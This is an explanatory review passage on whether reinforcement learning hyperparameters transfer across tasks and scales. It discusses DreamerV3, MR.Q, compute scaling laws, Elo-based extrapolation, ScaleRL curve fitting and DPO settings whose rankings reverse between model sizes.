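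Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will ever perform strongly in all environments. Finding a default that does reasonably well in most of them is a less demanding goal, and Omi and colleagues report some success with it in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. Good values from different environments often fell in the same broad regions, although tuning for each dataset still gave better results.

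### Agents published with one configuration

Some recent agents come with hyperparameters meant to work without tuning. The best known is DreamerV3, which has succeeded on more than 150 tasks with fixed hyperparameters, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025). Its most famous achievement is finding diamonds in Minecraft, though it does so only occasionally.

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested DreamerV3 and several other agents on 118 environments, using the settings each agent's creators recommend. DreamerV3 did best on the 57 Atari games. But it did worse than TD3 on five simulated robots from the Gym library, and it failed to learn the simulated dog and humanoid tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite.

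These failures don't show whether the problem was the settings or the algorithm. A different learning rate might have let DreamerV3 learn the humanoid tasks, or no configuration might have worked. Finding out would require a hyperparameter sweep on those tasks.

Fujimoto and colleagues also introduced an agent, MR.Q, which uses one configuration for every task. It did best on the Control Suite, both with images and with body measurements, and came slightly behind the best agent on Gym. On Atari it scored below DreamerV3, whose model has 40 times as many parameters. MR.Q can use one configuration partly because it puts different tasks into a common form. It converts observations and actions into vectors of a standard kind, divides its value targets by the average size of the rewards, and predicts rewards as categories spaced to cover both tiny and huge values.

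Design choices can still suit one benchmark and harm another. When MR.Q's reward categories were replaced with an ordinary squared error, its normalised score fell by 0.79 on Atari. On Gym it rose by 0.10, which may have been chance. A researcher who worked only on Gym could reasonably have chosen the squared error. MR.Q's designers could see its results on all four benchmarks, so those scores are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a fifth.

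Later work has extended DreamerV3 without retuning it for each task. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) uses one configuration, nearly identical to DreamerV3's, on benchmarks that include 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. *From Observations to Events* (2026) adds new hyperparameters to DreamerV3, chooses their values on six Atari games, and reports that these values carried over well to control tasks and to Craftax, a survival game with dungeons.

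Other researchers changed the settings before using DreamerV3:

- *ForagerSim* (2026) uses a much smaller network than the default, along with a smaller batch, shorter training sequences and 4 parallel environments instead of 16.
- *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) treats the model size and the amount of training per environment step as settings that need adjusting, and compares three values of the latter.
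- *Flying on Imagination* (2026), on drone navigation, sweeps four hyperparameters of a DreamerV3-style model, including two network sizes and the length of training sequences.
- *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers DreamerV3's discount factor and image resolution to match a rival's set-up.

Most of these changes affect how much computation and memory the agent uses, which any user with a limited budget has to decide. They mean that a test of "DreamerV3" often doesn't test its published configuration, though they don't show that the default learning rate or loss weights fail. Even the defaults can give different results in different versions of the code. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that a newer version of the official code performed differently on the Control Suite from earlier published results,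 probably because DreamerV3's creators had changed how the policy learns continuous actions.

### Predicting settings for larger runs

Scaling up a run on the same task changes less than moving to a new task, but the best settings can still shift, as the Atari experiments with two training lengths showed. A researcher can tune at several small sizes, fit a trend (called a scaling law) and extrapolate it, instead of copying values from a small run.

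For value-based agents, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall predictably as the agent makes more updates per environment step. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that the best learning rate also tends to fall as the network grows, but a default of 0.0003 was nearly as data-efficient as the best value at every size.

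Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct test in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy together with a prediction of its returns, on Craftax and on the space shooter Starpilot. They used seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per training run, and at each budget tried all 196 combinations of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four network sizes.

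Noise makes the best of 196 combinations hard to identify, so they resampled the seeds 1,000 times at each budget and recorded the winner each time. They then fitted power laws to all the winners:

best batch size = a × C^b

best learning rate = c × C^d

The laws were fitted on budgets up to 10¹⁶, and their predictions were tested at 10¹⁷. The table shows the returns from this test, followed by the exponents from a later fit that included the 10¹⁷ results.

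| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Return with predicted settings | 32.02 | 63.46 |
| Best return in the sweep | 32.30 | 64.76 |
| Batch size exponent, b | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Learning rate exponent, d | −0.023 | −0.082 |

The predicted settings came within 1% of the best return on Starpilot and within 2% on Craftax. The true gaps may be smaller, since the best return in a sweep is partly due to luck.

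This was not a very hard test, however, because reusing the best settings from 10¹⁶ might have worked nearly as well. With these exponents, ten times as much computation multiplies the best batch size by about 2.5 on Starpilot and 1.8 on Craftax, and the best learning rate by 0.95 and 0.83. Neighbouring values in the sweep differed by a factor of two for batch size and 1.4 for learning rate, so the reused settings would have been only about one step away in batch size.

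Zheng and colleagues' paper gives two conflicting exponents for how the best learning rate on Craftax changes with compute. The text reports a small positive exponent and notes that this contradicts the common belief that larger runs need lower learning rates, but the table of fitted values lists −0.082. The text probably describes the fit up to 10¹⁶ operations, and the table the later fit. The researchers used the negative exponent in their larger experiments, where the learning rate fell from 2^−10.17 at 10¹⁵ operations to 2^−11.00 at 10¹⁹. If adding one more compute budget to the fit can reverse the sign, the data show that the best learning rate changes slowly, but not whether it rises or falls.

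Fitting the laws also takes a lot of computation. If every combination had five seeds, as at 10¹⁷ operations, the full set of sweeps used about as much computation as 14 runs of 10¹⁹ operations. A sweep of the same size at 10¹⁹ would take 980 such runs. The method therefore saves much computation compared with a full sweep at 10¹⁹, but not compared with trying only three or four configurations there.

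### Why Elo extrapolated and return did not

Zheng and colleagues also wanted to predict how good a larger agent would be. Average return is hard to extrapolate because rewards don't increase steadily with skill. An agent may improve for a long time with little change in its return, then reach a new part of the game and collect many rewards at once.

They therefore used Elo, a rating system from chess. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game and compared each pair of agents on each version. The agent with the higher return won, and equal returns counted as half a win each. They turned the win rates into ratings and set a random policy's rating to zero. An agent that wins 76% of its comparisons with another is rated 200 points higher, whether it wins by one point of return or by fifty, so a sudden jump in rewards has much less effect on the rating.

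Elo rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, by about 241 points for every tenfold increase on Starpilot and 224 on Craftax. The fits cover computation up to 10¹⁷.

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 2,043.0 |
| Best Elo at 10¹⁸ | 1,110.7 | 2,087.5 |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 2,266.8 |
| Elo reached at 10¹⁹ | 1,312.3 | 2,185.9 |

A similar line for average return fitted the Starpilot data well but extrapolated poorly. On Craftax it did not even fit the smaller runs.

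The Elo predictions were good but not exact. An error of 80 points at 10¹⁹ corresponds to about 11 percentage points in win rate. On Craftax, the rating rose by only 98 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, less than half the expected 224, so the line may already be flattening. Elo also has no meaning outside the group of agents being compared, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how often a robot will drop a package.

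The same study fitted a law for the best network size. At 10¹⁸ operations, the predicted size was 31% too large on Starpilot and 3% too large on Craftax, but performed almost as well as the best size in both cases. With this law, the 10¹⁹-operation run scored 54.0% on Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result. But the laws minimise computation rather than interaction, so the run used 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier result, and the laws would be a poor guide for a physical robot.

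### Why a universal law is unlikely

On Craftax, a larger network outperformed a smaller one with a compute budget of 10¹⁴ operations, did worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and did better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the game's design explains this. Agents first learn to fight enemies on the first level. They later learn to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward, and stop fighting because they can enter without it. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and a smaller network can train on more frames with the same budget.

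Success rates for the two skills fit this account, although the researchers present it as a conjecture. They excluded the 10¹⁴ budget when fitting the Craftax laws. Someone who had tested only the budgets around this reversal could have concluded that larger runs need smaller networks.

This is why they doubt that a single law holds for every environment. The trend depends on how a game's rewards interact with what the agent has already learned, and it could reverse in another game at a size nobody has tested. Their evidence comes from one algorithm and two games, and they think other algorithms might scale differently.

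### Extrapolating the training of language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. A single run can take so much computation that a sweep at full size is out of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and use it to predict the rest:

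R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Learning curves can cross here too, because a method that learns quickly may have a low ceiling. Suppose two methods start at 0.2 and both have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 3,000. The first leads until 5,000 GPU-hours. After 100,000, it has reached about 0.50 and the second about 0.59. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches sometimes did better early on, but larger ones overtook them.

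ScaleRL, a recipe combining the best choices from the experiments, was used to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve of performance against compute, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, closely matched the results from the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL suggested an error of about ±0.02 in the curve's estimate of the performance ceiling.

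This is good evidence that the progress of a stable run is predictable, but it does not test whether hyperparameters carry over to a larger model. The curve describes one run with one configuration, and the main test only doubled the amount of training. The predictions worked best for recipes that trained stably, and they concern problems similar to the training problems. With small batches, performance on other benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising.

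### Rankings that reversed with model size

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, directly tested whether hyperparameters transfer between model sizes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed dataset of answer pairs, one preferred and one rejected, so tuning requires computation but no new interaction. The main hyperparameters are the learning rate and β, which controls the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the original model.

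The researchers trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, under the same nine combinations of learning rate and β. They ranked the combinations by the quality of the models' chat answers, as judged by another language model. The rankings for the two smallest models agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and those for the three largest had correlations between 0.48 and 0.82. But every correlation between a small model and a large one was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

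Each combination had only one training run. Rankings of nine items are also noisy, since two unrelated rankings would typically correlate at about 0.35, positive or negative. The smallest model's ranking also depended on the judge. Still, noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would not usually produce such consistent agreement within each group.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst hyperparameter settings differed by about 295 Elo points, more than DPO's whole benefit of 176. Across all eleven benchmarks, the best of the nine combinations for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. Changing the training data could do as much harm, since for the two largest models, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst for another.

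### What separates the successes from the failures

A gradual shift in the best learning rate can produce both the DPO reversals and the scaling laws. Suppose a small model learns best at a rate of 0.000004 and a large one at 0.000001. If a researcher tests 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000004, the two models will rank the values in opposite orders, although the best value has moved only by a factor of four. Copying a value from one size to another ignores this shift, but a law fitted at several sizes can follow it. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best rate tended to fall with model size, though it rose between the two smallest models. Because they had only five sizes and the trend changed direction once, they do not treat it as a law.

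Whether hyperparameters carry over also depends on how wide the range of good values is. The default learning rate for value-based agents worked at every size because values near the best one did almost as well, so even a crude prediction of the best value is good enough. In the DPO experiments, by contrast, a small change in the settings could remove the whole benefit of training.

Settings also carry over better between similar problems. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for programs that design molecules, measures how much performance drops when settings tuned on one task are used on another. For three of the four methods, the drop was larger when the two tasks were in different categories. But similarity can be hard to judge in advance. The Atari games Kangaroo and Gopher look alike to a user, with the same screen and controls, but they need different batch sizes.

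A short trial on the target task is therefore a useful check on borrowed settings. In the DPO experiments, rankings after about 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. A trial can be too short, though. In the Atari experiments, 100,000 steps were only 1% of the longer runs, and most of the settings that were best at that point did not remain so.
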